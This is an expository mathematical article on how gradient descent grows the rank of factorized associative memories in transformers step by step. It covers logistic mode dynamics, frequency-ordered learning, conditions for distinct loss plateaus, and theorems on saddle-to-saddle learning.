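# Incremental Rank Growth When Gradient Descent Learns Factorized Associative Memories

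## Storing associations in one matrix or in a product of two

Incremental rank growth can occur when a neural network's weight matrix is the product of two trained matrices that both start small. Gradient descent then tends to build up the product one direction at a time, so its rank rises in steps, and the training loss falls in steps with flat stretches between them. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many such products, and some appear to hold learned associations, such as which country goes with which city. If a product gains its directions one by one, it also gains its associations in some order, which raises the questions of what determines that order and how long each step takes.

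### A memory made of outer products

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each input token x has an embedding e_x, a vector of d numbers, and each possible answer y has an output vector u_y. An associative memory is a matrix W that maps the embedding of an input token to a vector that scores highest on the associated answer. The score of answer y is the inner product u_yᵀWe_x, and the memory returns the answer with the highest score. With f(x) for the correct answer to x, the simplest such matrix is

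W = Σ_x u_f(x) e_xᵀ.

Each term is an outer product, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u_f(x) times the j-th entry of e_x. Multiplying the term by a vector v gives u_f(x) scaled by the inner product of e_x and v. The result is therefore in the direction of u_f(x) when v matches e_x, and zero when v is perpendicular to e_x.

In a small example, Paris, Rome and Cairo have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and Egypt, France and Italy have the same three vectors, in that order, as output vectors. Summing the outer products of each country's output vector with its capital's embedding gives a matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the embedding of Paris gives (0, 1, 0), which scores 0 on Egypt, 1 on France and 0 on Italy.

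*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) connects this construction to the correlation-matrix memories that Anderson and Kohonen described in 1972. Its modern use in the study of transformers relies on the fact that the vectors need not be perpendicular. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) points out that random vectors of length about one in d dimensions have inner products of only about 1/√d. If the embeddings of Paris and Rome had an inner product of 0.2, Paris would give Italy a score of 0.2 instead of 0, and France would still score highest. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that this tolerance lets a d-by-d matrix hold far more than d associations, up to roughly d².

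Gradient descent produces matrices of this kind without an explicit constraint. Bietti and colleagues proved that, for fixed embeddings and the usual language-model loss, the gradient with respect to W is a weighted sum of outer products of output vectors and embeddings. The trained matrix is therefore a multiple of the starting matrix plus such a sum, whose weights depend on the data and the length of training.

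### Modes, rank and stable rank

The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix W as a sum of outer products, W = s₁l₁r₁ᵀ + s₂l₂r₂ᵀ + …. The left vectors l are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the right vectors r. The singular values s are non-negative and in decreasing order. A left vector, its right vector and their singular value make up a mode. In the first mode, W maps an input along r₁ to an output along l₁, scaled by s₁. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero.

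In the example of the three cities, each association is a separate mode, all three singular values equal 1, and the rank is 3. A mode can also hold a pattern that several associations share. Suppose the inputs are Paris and Lyon, the answers are France and Italy, and both cities go with France. The matrix then has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and it stores both associations with rank 1. Its only mode has singular value √2 and maps the direction the two cities share to France.

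Rank is a poor measure of a network during training, because a matrix of random numbers has full rank however small the numbers are. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01 has rank 2, although its second mode contributes almost nothing. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For this matrix it is 1.0001. It rises to 1.25 if the smaller entry grows to 0.5, and to 2 if the entries are equal.

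The association matrix is the average over the training data of the outer product of target vector and input vector, so it weights each association by its frequency. If Paris makes up 60 percent of the examples, Rome 30 percent and Cairo 10 percent, this matrix has singular values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its rank is still 3, but its stable rank is only about 1.3.

### Where a transformer multiplies two trained matrices

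A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text, and its layers add to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the transformer's equations to make the products of weight matrices visible. Each attention head, which carries information from one position to another, contains two such products. The head computes a query W_Q x_t at the current position t and a key W_K x_s at each position s it can read from. Their inner product, the attention score, is x_sᵀW_KᵀW_Q x_t, so it depends on the key and query matrices only through the product W_KᵀW_Q. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values W_V x_s with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. Averaging combines vectors from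 different positions without mixing their coordinates, so the value and output matrices also combine into one product, W_O W_V.

A third product, W_U W_E, combines the matrices at the model's input and output. The embedding matrix W_E turns the current token into a vector, and the output projection W_U turns a vector into scores for the next token. Their product gives the scores along the direct path, which skips all the layers. This path can only represent which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues.

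In practice, no one multiplies these matrices out, because keeping them separate takes much less computation. A head often works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the vectors it reads have hundreds or tens of thousands. The rank of the product also can't exceed the head's dimension. The optimizer updates the factors, not their product directly, and this is what matters for the theory of training.

| Pair of trained matrices | What the pair does | What can stand between them |
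|---|---|---|
| Key and query, W_KᵀW_Q | Scores how strongly one position attends to another | Normalization of keys and queries; position encoding |
| Output and value, W_O W_V | Turns an attended token into a contribution to the result | A gate on the output of the head |
| Output projection and embedding, W_U W_E | Scores the next token from the current one | Layer normalization |
| The two matrices of a feed-forward layer | Transform the vector at each position | A nonlinear function |

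In an attention head, the key and query matrices form one product, and the output and value matrices form another. The softmax comes between these products, so the four matrices cannot be combined into one. The two matrices of a feed-forward layer do not form a plain product, because a nonlinear function acts between them.

Several recent designs also break up the attention products. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the normalization of queries and keys as a common component of modern language models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. It divides each query and each key by its length, up to a constant, before the inner product. In language models of 190 million parameters, Tao and colleagues exchanged the lengths of keys between tokens from different texts. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with normalization,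 so key lengths had almost no effect on the loss with normalization. This matters for any theory of small initialization because, with normalization, shrinking W_K and W_Q no longer shrinks the attention scores.

*Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) describes a head modelled on Qwen3-Next that combines several of these changes. Besides normalization, it has rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the position. The rotation is linear and untrained, so the score for two tokens at a given distance still comes from a product, with a fixed rotation in the middle. The head also multiplies its output by a sigmoid gate, an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1, before applying W_O. According to *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the benefit of such a gate probably comes from the nonlinearity it places between W_V and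 W_O, which would otherwise form a single low-rank linear map. Three query heads share one set of keys and values, so one key matrix belongs to three products.

Layer normalization is a milder obstacle. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, arguing that the neighbouring weights can absorb it, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input.

It is also unclear how far trained transformers store facts in a lookup matrix. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorize the edges of a graph. The learned embeddings reflected distances between nodes that had never appeared together, which a lookup table over arbitrary vectors would not produce. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to memorize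 random pairings of subjects and attributes. When they replaced the subject embeddings with suitable new ones and kept the feed-forward layer frozen, the model recalled new pairings, so that layer could not have been a lookup table of the facts. Both results come from small artificial tasks. They cast more doubt on the idea that a separate memory links fixed embeddings than on the role of products, because in the simplest model of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the score of a pair is the inner product of two trained embeddings, which is also a factorized memory.

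### Training the matrix directly

Much of the theory studies a single matrix instead of a product of two. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), a study of optimizers, defines a linear associative memory as a trainable matrix between fixed embeddings. Bietti and colleagues set W_Q to the identity matrix so that W_K is the only weight matrix in the attention scores, and Nichani and colleagues treat each attention product as a single matrix when they analyse training. This unfactorized case provides a baseline for judging the effect of factorization.

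The analysis uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights θ follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where L is the loss. For example, let W be a 2-by-2 matrix that starts at zero, and let the loss be half the squared distance from W to the diagonal matrix M with entries 2 and 1. The flow is dW/dt = M − W, with the solution W(t) = (1 − exp(−t))M. Both modes start growing immediately and stay in the ratio 2 to 1. The rank therefore jumps from 0 to 2 as soon as training starts, and the stable rank is 1.25 from then on.

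Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, worked out the corresponding case for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. For one example, the loss is the logarithm of Σ_z exp(u_zᵀWe_x), where u_zᵀWe_x is the score of answer z, minus the score of the correct answer. Every score is linear in W, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so the loss is convex in W. It therefore has no saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction.

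Convexity also rules out a staircase, in which the loss stays level for a while and then drops. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², the squared length of the gradient. This rate changes by −2∇LᵀH∇L per unit of time, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a convex loss that quantity is never positive, so the loss curve never gets steeper.

The full course of training has a closed form when the embeddings are perpendicular and there are two possible answers. An update for one token then leaves the scores of the others unchanged, and each token has a single quantity to follow, its margin m, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The model gives the wrong answer the probability 1/(1 + exp m), and the margin grows in proportion to it:

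dm/dt = c/(1 + exp m), with c = p(x)‖e_x‖²‖u₁ − u₂‖²,

where p(x) is the frequency of the token. Rearranged, this reads (1 + exp m) dm = c dt. Integrating from m = 0 gives

m + exp(m) = ct + 1.

(The article's main text omits the 1 from the formula, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.) From the start, the margin grows linearly, like ct/2. Later it grows like log(ct), because the model already gives the right answer nearly all the probability and little error remains to drive further growth.

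Suppose that two tokens occur with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 and that all vectors have length one and are perpendicular. Then c is 1.8 for the frequent token and 0.2 for the rare one, and the formula gives these margins:

| Time t | Frequent token | Rare token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.098 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 0.79 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 5.17 | 2.90 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 5.28 | 1.4 |

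The frequent association has the larger margin from the start, nearly in proportion to its frequency. As its growth slows, the gap between the two margins settles at log 9, about 2.2. Both margins keep growing, so their ratio tends to 1. Cabannes and colleagues proved more generally that, with orthonormal embeddings and any number of answers, the direction in which W finally grows does not depend on the frequencies. In the example, the rare token's correct answer also ranks first as soon as training begins, because its margin is immediately positive. One large gradient step from zero is enough to store every association.

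Overlapping embeddings complicate this picture. Suppose the two tokens have different answers and their embeddings have inner product ρ. At the start, the margin of the rare token changes in proportion to p₂ − ρp₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of the common and the rare token. With frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is negative, so learning the common association at first reduces the rare token's margin. An individual association can therefore be learned late even without factorization. Under gradient flow, the total loss still falls throughout, though ever more slowly, and both margins end up positive. With large finite steps, the loss can spike, and Cabannes and colleagues observed such spikes and oscillating margins in simulations and in a small two-layer transformer.

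Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) extended the study of overlapping embeddings to finite data in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*. They analyzed the first few gradient steps of a one-layer transformer that must also find the relevant token in a sequence. In this setting, longer sequences require more examples or higher-dimensional embeddings.

### Zero becomes a saddle

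Cabannes and colleagues note that their model leaves out factorized parameterizations. A factorized version replaces W with AB and trains both factors. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the chain rule gives the gradient GBᵀ for A and AᵀG for B. Each factor's gradient contains the other factor, so both gradients are zero at A = B = 0 even where G is not. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis of attention on diagonal factors, where each entry of one factor grows at a rate proportional to the matching entry of the other.

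Factorization turns zero into a saddle, as a single association with two possible answers shows. Suppose its margin is m = ab, where a and b are trained numbers, and the loss is still log(1 + exp(−m)). At a = b = 0, the matrix of second derivatives has rows (0, −1/2) and (−1/2, 0), with eigenvalues −1/2 and 1/2. The loss therefore curves downward along a = b and upward along a = −b. If the margin itself is trained instead, the same loss has a slope of −1/2 at zero and no saddle anywhere.

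When the matrix is trained directly with c = 1, the margin leaves zero at speed 1/2. In the factorized version its speed is (a² + b²)/(1 + exp m), which for a = b = 0.01 is about 0.0001, five thousand times slower. Factors that start at exactly zero would never move, so training has to begin with small nonzero entries of some typical size α, the initialization scale. The product then has size about α². The factors must grow away from the saddle before any association can lower the loss noticeably, and the question is how long this takes for each direction of W.

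## The exact solution for square loss

Under square loss, an exact formula gives the time each direction of W takes to leave zero. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived it in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for linear networks, which apply weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. A linear network with one hidden layer maps an input x to ABx, so it is the same model as a factorized memory. The square loss is half the squared distance between the target vector y and the output ABx, averaged over the training data. Language models use cross-entropy instead, but square loss makes the equations solvable because its gradient is linear in W.

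### Two gradient equations and a conserved difference

The gradient depends on the data through two averages. One is the association matrix C, the average of yxᵀ. The other is Q, the average of xxᵀ, which measures how often and how strongly each input direction occurs. For a single matrix W, the gradient is G = WQ − C. Inserting it into the factors' gradients, GBᵀ and AᵀG, gives their gradient flow:

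dA/dt = EBᵀ and dB/dt = AᵀE, with E = C − ABQ.

The matrix E is the remaining error and reaches zero when W fits the data as well as any matrix can. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the coupling of the two equations as feedback, because the size of each factor sets the speed of the other. Two small factors therefore grow slowly at first, then faster and faster, until the shrinking error stops their growth.

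One combination of the factors never changes. The product rule gives

d(AᵀA)/dt = AᵀEBᵀ + BEᵀA,

and the derivative of BBᵀ is the same expression. The difference AᵀA − BBᵀ therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. Nothing in this calculation depends on what E is, so the law holds for every loss that depends on the factors only through their product. Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models*, used such conservation laws to solve the flow exactly from starts that need not be small or balanced.

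In a balanced start, the difference is zero. With small random factors, its entries are only of order α². These entries stay that small while A and B grow to order one, so the mismatch becomes negligible.

### Splitting the product into modes

The matrix equations become much simpler under two assumptions. The first is that the inputs are whitened, meaning that someone has rescaled them so that Q is the identity matrix. The second is that the factors start aligned with C. Let C have singular values σ_i with left vectors l_i and right vectors r_i. An aligned start has the form

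A = Σ_i a_i l_i h_iᵀ and B = Σ_i b_i h_i r_iᵀ,

where the h_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the inner dimension that A and B share. Multiplying the two gives AB = Σ_i a_i b_i l_i r_iᵀ, so the product has the same singular vectors as C, and so does the error E. The flow then changes only the numbers a_i and b_i, and each pair evolves without influence from the others:

da/dt = b(σ − ab) and db/dt = a(σ − ab).

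The conservation law now says that a² − b² is constant. The strength of the mode in W is s = ab, and the product rule gives ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s). With a balanced start, a = b and a² + b² = 2s, which leaves one equation for each mode:

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

Requiring a = b loses little generality. Near zero, the sum a + b grows like exp(σt) and the difference a − b shrinks like exp(−σt), so a and b soon become almost equal. If a starts at zero and b at √2·α, the mode's strength while it is small is α² sinh(2σt), which quickly approaches half of the α² exp(2σt) that a balanced start at s = α² would give. This very unbalanced start therefore delays the mode by only log(2)/(2σ). The one exception is a = −b, where the flow returns to the saddle at zero, but a random start has zero probability of meeting this condition exactly.

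One-hot inputs, vectors with a single 1 in the position of the current token, are closer to a memory for tokens. They are not whitened. Their matrix Q is diagonal and contains the token frequencies. Suppose that every token has its own answer and that the output vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Then each association is one mode of C, and its singular value is the frequency p of its token. The error of this mode is p − ps, because a rare token contributes rarely both to the target and to its correction. The equation becomes

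ds/dt = 2ps(1 − s).

The strength now ends at 1 for every association, whereas with whitened inputs it ends at σ.

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, covered both cases with the equation ds/dt = 2s(σ − λs), where λ is the mean square of the inputs along the mode's right vector. The equation is exact if the right singular vectors of C are also eigenvectors of Q. Their theorem on sequential learning permits a small mismatch, but the permitted size shrinks extremely fast with α. At α = 0.001 it would be about 10⁻⁴⁰, so in practice the theorem requires exact agreement. One-hot inputs with distinct answers meet this condition, but tokens that share an answer generally do not.

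### The logistic curve and the activation time

The mode equation is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. Dividing both sides by s(σ − s) and integrating gives

s/(σ − s) = [s₀/(σ − s₀)] exp(2σt),

where s₀ is the initial strength. The left side is the ratio of what the mode has learned to what it still lacks, and this ratio grows exponentially from beginning to end. Solving for s gives an S-shaped curve:

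s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1) exp(−2σt)).

The mode reaches half its final strength when the ratio equals 1, which happens at t = log(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ). Since s₀ is about α², this is close to

log(1/α)/σ,

the activation time of the mode. The approximation drops a term log(σ)/(2σ), which does not depend on α and matters less the smaller the start. For one-hot inputs with distinct answers, the half-learning time is log(1/s₀ − 1)/(2p), and the activation time is log(1/α)/p.

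As Saxe and colleagues stressed, a mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its singular value and depends only weakly on its starting size. Doubling σ halves the activation time, while making α ten times smaller adds only 2.3/σ. For most of this time, the mode has no visible effect. A mode that starts at one millionth of its final strength has reached only about one thousandth of it halfway through its activation time.

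If the matrix is instead trained directly with whitened inputs, all modes grow in proportion to 1 − exp(−t), as in the earlier 2-by-2 example, and reach half strength at the same time, log 2. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes the same difference, with modes rising together along exponential curves in direct training and one after another along S-shaped curves in factorized training. With whitened inputs, the order of learning therefore comes entirely from the factorization.

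With one-hot inputs, the directly trained matrix follows ds/dt = p(1 − s), where p is the input token's frequency, and the solution is s = 1 − exp(−pt). Kunstner and Bach (2025) studied this model, in which W predicts the next token from the current one, in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. They showed that the learning rate for each input token equals its frequency, so the model learns frequent associations first even without a second factor.

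### Three associations, learned both ways

A small example shows the effect of the second factor. Three tokens have frequencies p of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each has its own answer. Every mode starts at s = 10⁻⁶ in the factorized memory (α = 0.001) and at zero in the directly trained matrix. In both cases the loss is half the sum of p(1 − s)² over the three tokens, so it starts at 0.5 and falls by p/2 for each association the model fully learns.

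| Frequency | Half-learning time, product AB | Half-learning time, W trained directly | Loss after this association and all more frequent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 23.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 34.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

Both models learn the associations in the same order, with the same ratios between learning times. The product takes about ten times as long for each association, because its half-learning time is log(10⁶)/(2p), compared with log(2)/p for the direct matrix. Learning frequent facts before rare ones is therefore no evidence that a network is factorized. Slow learning of rare tokens is no evidence either, since Kunstner and Bach proved that the direct model can need a number of gradient steps almost proportional to the vocabulary size when word frequencies are as uneven as in ordinary text. They confirmed the prediction on web text with a vocabulary of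 32,000 tokens.

The difference is in the course of the loss between these times:

| Model and time | Strength, p = 0.5 | Strength, p = 0.3 | Strength, p = 0.2 | Loss | Stable rank of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, t = 10 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 0.489 | 1.00 |
| Product, t = 18 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.236 | 1.00 |
| Product, t = 28 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.087 | 1.91 |
| Product, t = 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00002 | 2.97 |
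| Direct, t = 1 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.241 | 1.65 |
| Direct, t = 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.141 | 1.75 |
| Direct, t = 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.076 | 1.89 |
| Direct, t = 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.029 | 2.13 |

The loss of the product stays near 0.5 for the first ten units of time, then falls to zero in three drops, slowing near 0.25 and again near 0.1. The loss of the direct matrix is convex, so it falls ever more slowly. At t = 1.8, the direct matrix contains a sizeable part of all three associations, whereas the product at t = 18 contains one almost complete association and very little of the other two.

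An association takes equally long to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength in the product, where the time is log(81)/(2p), and in the direct matrix, where it is log(9)/p. For the most frequent token, both rises last 4.4 units of time. Factorization delays the rise, so the product reaches 10 percent at t = 11.6, compared with t = 0.2 for the direct matrix. The product's rise is more abrupt only relative to the long wait before it. The delay is longer for rarer tokens, which separates the three rises in time.

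Two features of the example come from its special start. First, the stable rank of the product starts at 3, because all three modes have the same tiny strength. It falls to about 1 as the first mode outgrows the others, and only then climbs in steps. Second, the correct answer to every token has the highest score from the beginning, since its score is s and all the others are zero. The steps are therefore visible in the loss, while accuracy is 100% throughout, which a random start would not guarantee.

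The same formula has some predictive value outside linear networks. Nam and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a two-layer nonlinear network learned a mixture of parity problems, some much more frequent than others. Each problem was to determine whether the sum of certain input bits was odd or even. The researchers fitted a factorized linear model to the learning curve of the most frequent problem, and the model then predicted when the network would learn the others. However, they had given the model a feature for each problem, while the network had to learn those features.

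### When the steps are distinct

Neighbouring steps overlap unless their activation times are further apart than the transitions are long. Suppose a transition lasts from 10 to 90 percent of the final strength. With one-hot inputs and distinct answers, an association of frequency p is then in transition from (log(1/s₀) − log 9)/(2p) to (log(1/s₀) + log 9)/(2p), for small s₀. In the example, the three transitions last from 11.6 to 16.0, from 19.4 to 26.7 and from 29.0 to 40.0. They don't overlap, but the pauses between them are short, which is why the loss at t = 18 is already somewhat below 0.25. If s starts at 10⁻¹² instead, the half-learning times double to 27.6, 46.1 and 69.1. The transitions take as long as before, so the plateaus become much flatter and longer.

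The general condition depends on the ratio r of the two frequencies. The transitions are separate if

s₀ < 9^(−(r+1)/(r−1)).

If one token is twice as frequent as the next, a starting value of 0.001 is small enough for their associations to rise one after the other. A frequency ratio of 1.5 requires about 0.00002, and a ratio of 1.1 requires about 10⁻²⁰. If the frequencies are equal, the two associations rise together however small the starting value is.

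Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved bounds of this kind for a simplified model in which each singular value is a power of a single trained number. They call learning incremental if the larger of two values nearly converges before the smaller changes much. With two factors, this requires a starting size that is exponentially small in 1/(r − 1), so they concluded that distinct steps are possible but hard to see in practice. With three or more factors, the starting size has to shrink only like a power of r − 1. They also showed that the exponential dependence for two factors persists when gradient descent takes finite steps, as long as the learning rate is below roughly 0.8 divided by the largest singular value. Gidel and colleagues also proved that learning is sequential when the steps are finite but small enough.

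These conditions are hard to meet for a vocabulary of words. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. If associations followed this law and had distinct answers, the ratio between neighbours would be (k + 1)/k, and separating their transitions would require s₀ below 9^(−(2k+1)). From s₀ = 10⁻⁶, the first three transitions would be separate, but the fourth would overlap with the third. Each association would still activate at its own time, but the total loss would soon decline smoothly. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, proved a corresponding result for large matrices with whitened inputs. When the singular values of C fill an interval, the steps merge into a front that moves continuously from the largest values to the smallest.

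### Starting without alignment

An aligned start requires knowing the singular vectors of C, which training is supposed to find. From a random start, the modes interfere with one another because their vectors in the inner dimension overlap. Saxe and colleagues could not solve this case in general, so they tested it by simulation. Their network had 32 hidden units and learned to map 32 perpendicular inputs to vectors of 1,000 features. When it started from small random weights, its modes followed the logistic curves reasonably well, as did the modes of a network with a nonlinear hidden layer. They cautioned that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

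A closed-form solution makes it possible to prove that the order of learning survives. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, studied a symmetric problem in which the second factor is the transpose of the first, so that W = AAᵀ. The target C is also symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues. With whitened inputs, and with the loss scaled so that each aligned mode obeys the same equation as before, the flow of W is

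dW/dt = WC + CW − 2W².

This equation is quadratic in W, but the inverse of W obeys a linear one. If C and the initial matrix W₀ are invertible, the solution is

W(t)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ + exp(−Ct)(W₀⁻¹ − C⁻¹)exp(−Ct).

The matrix exp(−Ct) shrinks each singular direction of C by the factor exp(−σ_i t). The second term dominates at the start because the entries of W₀⁻¹ are of order 1/α². In the basis of the singular vectors of C, the (i, j) entry of the second term shrinks like exp(−(σ_i + σ_j)t). The diagonal entry for direction i falls to order one at about t = log(1/α)/σ_i, which is the activation time from the aligned case.

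Between the activation times of modes k and k + 1, the part of W⁻¹ for the first k directions has settled near its final value. The diagonal entries for the other directions are still very large, so W is almost zero there. The entries that link a learned direction i to an unlearned direction j contribute to W only in proportion to exp(−(σ_i − σ_j)t), which is small by then. W is therefore close to the best rank-k approximation of C, which keeps the k largest singular values and sets the rest to zero.

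Min and Vidal turned this argument into explicit time windows. Within the k-th window, W differs from the best rank-k approximation by at most a chosen tolerance ε, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. If the singular values are distinct and W starts at size α², the window is

log(c₊/α²)/(2σ_k) ≤ t ≤ log(c₋/α²)/(2σ_{k+1}).

The constants c₊ and c₋ depend on ε, on the largest singular value, and on the shape of the initialization, but not on α. The window for the last mode never closes. For every other mode, both ends of the window move later as α shrinks, and its length grows in proportion to log(1/α).

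For instance, suppose C has singular values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, W starts at 10⁻⁶ times the identity matrix, and the tolerance is 0.05. This start is aligned, so the constants are c₊ = 5 and c₋ = 0.05. W is close to the best rank-1 approximation of C from t = 15.4 to 18.0, to the best rank-2 approximation from t = 25.7 to 27.1, and to C itself from t = 38.6 onwards.

The theorem for general starts has the same form but more conservative constants. In this example, even with the most favourable starting shape, it guarantees all the windows only if W begins below about 5 × 10⁻¹². The simulations by Saxe and colleagues, in which modes began at around 10⁻⁶, suggest that the logistic description is useful well outside the guaranteed range.

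The symmetric problem also differs from a transformer's products in two ways. Its factors are transposes of each other, and the inner dimension must be at least as large as W, since W₀ could not be invertible otherwise. An attention head has a much smaller inner dimension. Martin and colleagues treated separate factors A and B and allowed a narrow inner dimension, again with whitened inputs. Their method places A on top of Bᵀ to form one tall matrix Z. For a balanced start, the two gradient equations combine into

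dZ/dt = HZ − ½ZZᵀZ,

where H is a symmetric matrix with C and Cᵀ in its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. The nonzero eigenvalues of H are the singular values of C and their negatives. Each positive eigenvalue σ_i belongs to a vector that joins l_i to r_i, so growth along it makes the two factors line up with the same mode. As Martin and colleagues note, Fukumizu had found the closed-form solution for balanced starts in 1998.

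Their own initialization is slightly unbalanced because A begins at zero, while B has perpendicular rows in random directions, each of length √2·α. They proved that, in the limit of small α, W at time t = c·log(1/α) consists of exactly the modes of C whose singular values exceed 1/c, as long as the inner dimension is large enough to include them. Mode i therefore appears at log(1/α)/σ_i, matching the aligned calculation. Its directions approach those of C much earlier, while the loss is still at its initial value. This effect is called silent alignment. In simulations with 24 and 96 input dimensions, the loss curves came closer to the predicted staircase as the initial weights became smaller.

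These closed forms all require whitened inputs, and one-hot tokens of unequal frequency are not whitened. For one-hot tokens, the exact solution still requires an aligned start. Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to occur without whitening, because the terms containing Q are negligible while the factors are small. These terms matter later in training. If Q and C have different singular directions, the order of learning may then depend on the path the weights take, not just on the singular values of C.

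## Theorems on the path from saddle to saddle

The closed forms for whitened inputs describe all of training, but only for square loss. More general theorems describe how the flow moves from one low-rank product to the next, and some cover other losses and nonlinear networks. These theorems describe the limit of very small α, and several prove only the first of these moves.

### Why a low-rank fit is a saddle

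Let the loss be any smooth convex function f of the product W = AB. Suppose the flow has come to rest at a product of rank k, and no nearby matrix of rank k or less has a lower loss. Let R = −∇f(W) be the direction in which a directly trained matrix would still move. The factors are at rest, so RBᵀ and AᵀR are both zero, which makes every mode of R perpendicular to every mode of W. If R is zero, W is a global minimum, because f is convex. Otherwise, moving W along R would lower the loss, and this change would consist entirely of modes perpendicular to those already in W.

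Adding such a direction requires an unused direction in the factors' inner dimension. Let h be a unit vector along it, so that Ah and hᵀB are zero. Adding εlhᵀ to A and εhrᵀ to B, with unit vectors l and r, changes the product by exactly ε²lrᵀ and lowers the loss by about ε²lᵀRr. This drop is largest when l and r are the top singular vectors of R, where it equals ε² times the top singular value. The loss therefore curves downward, and the low-rank fit is a saddle. Spreading the same amount of change over several modes of R replaces the top singular value with a weighted average of their singular values, which is smaller. Changes within the directions already in use do not lower the loss, because W is already the best nearby matrix of its rank.

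Near the saddle, a small component along a mode of R grows like exp(σt), where σ is that mode's singular value. The top mode outgrows the others, so the flow tends to leave along a single rank-one direction. For square loss with whitened inputs, R is the association matrix C minus the modes already learned. If C has singular values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the flow leaves the rank-1 saddle along the mode with singular value 0.3.

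If the inner dimension has no unused directions, as when the rank of an attention product has reached the head dimension, this escape does not exist and training ends at the low-rank fit.

### Greedy low-rank learning

If the flow always left a saddle in this way, a simple algorithm could predict its path. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, formulated that algorithm and called it greedy low-rank learning. They worked with the symmetric product W = UUᵀ, to which the general case reduces if one stacks A on top of Bᵀ. The algorithm has four steps:

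1. Start with W = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Find the top eigenvector of −∇f(W). If its eigenvalue is zero or negative, stop, because W already minimizes f among symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues.
3. Append a very small multiple of this eigenvector to U as a new column.
4. Run gradient descent on all columns until it comes to rest, then return to step 2.

Older greedy methods for the same problem fix the directions they find and adjust only their coefficients. Here the old columns keep training with the new one, so a direction learned early can still change later.

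For the first phase, Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow and the algorithm agree in the limit of small initialization. They assumed that the top eigenvalue of −∇f(0) is positive and larger than the second, and that the starting matrix has some overlap with the top eigenvector. However, their bound on the distance between the two paths shrinks slowly with the size of the starting matrix. If the two largest eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.3, the bound is proportional to the sixth root of that size, so making the matrix a million times smaller reduces the bound only tenfold.

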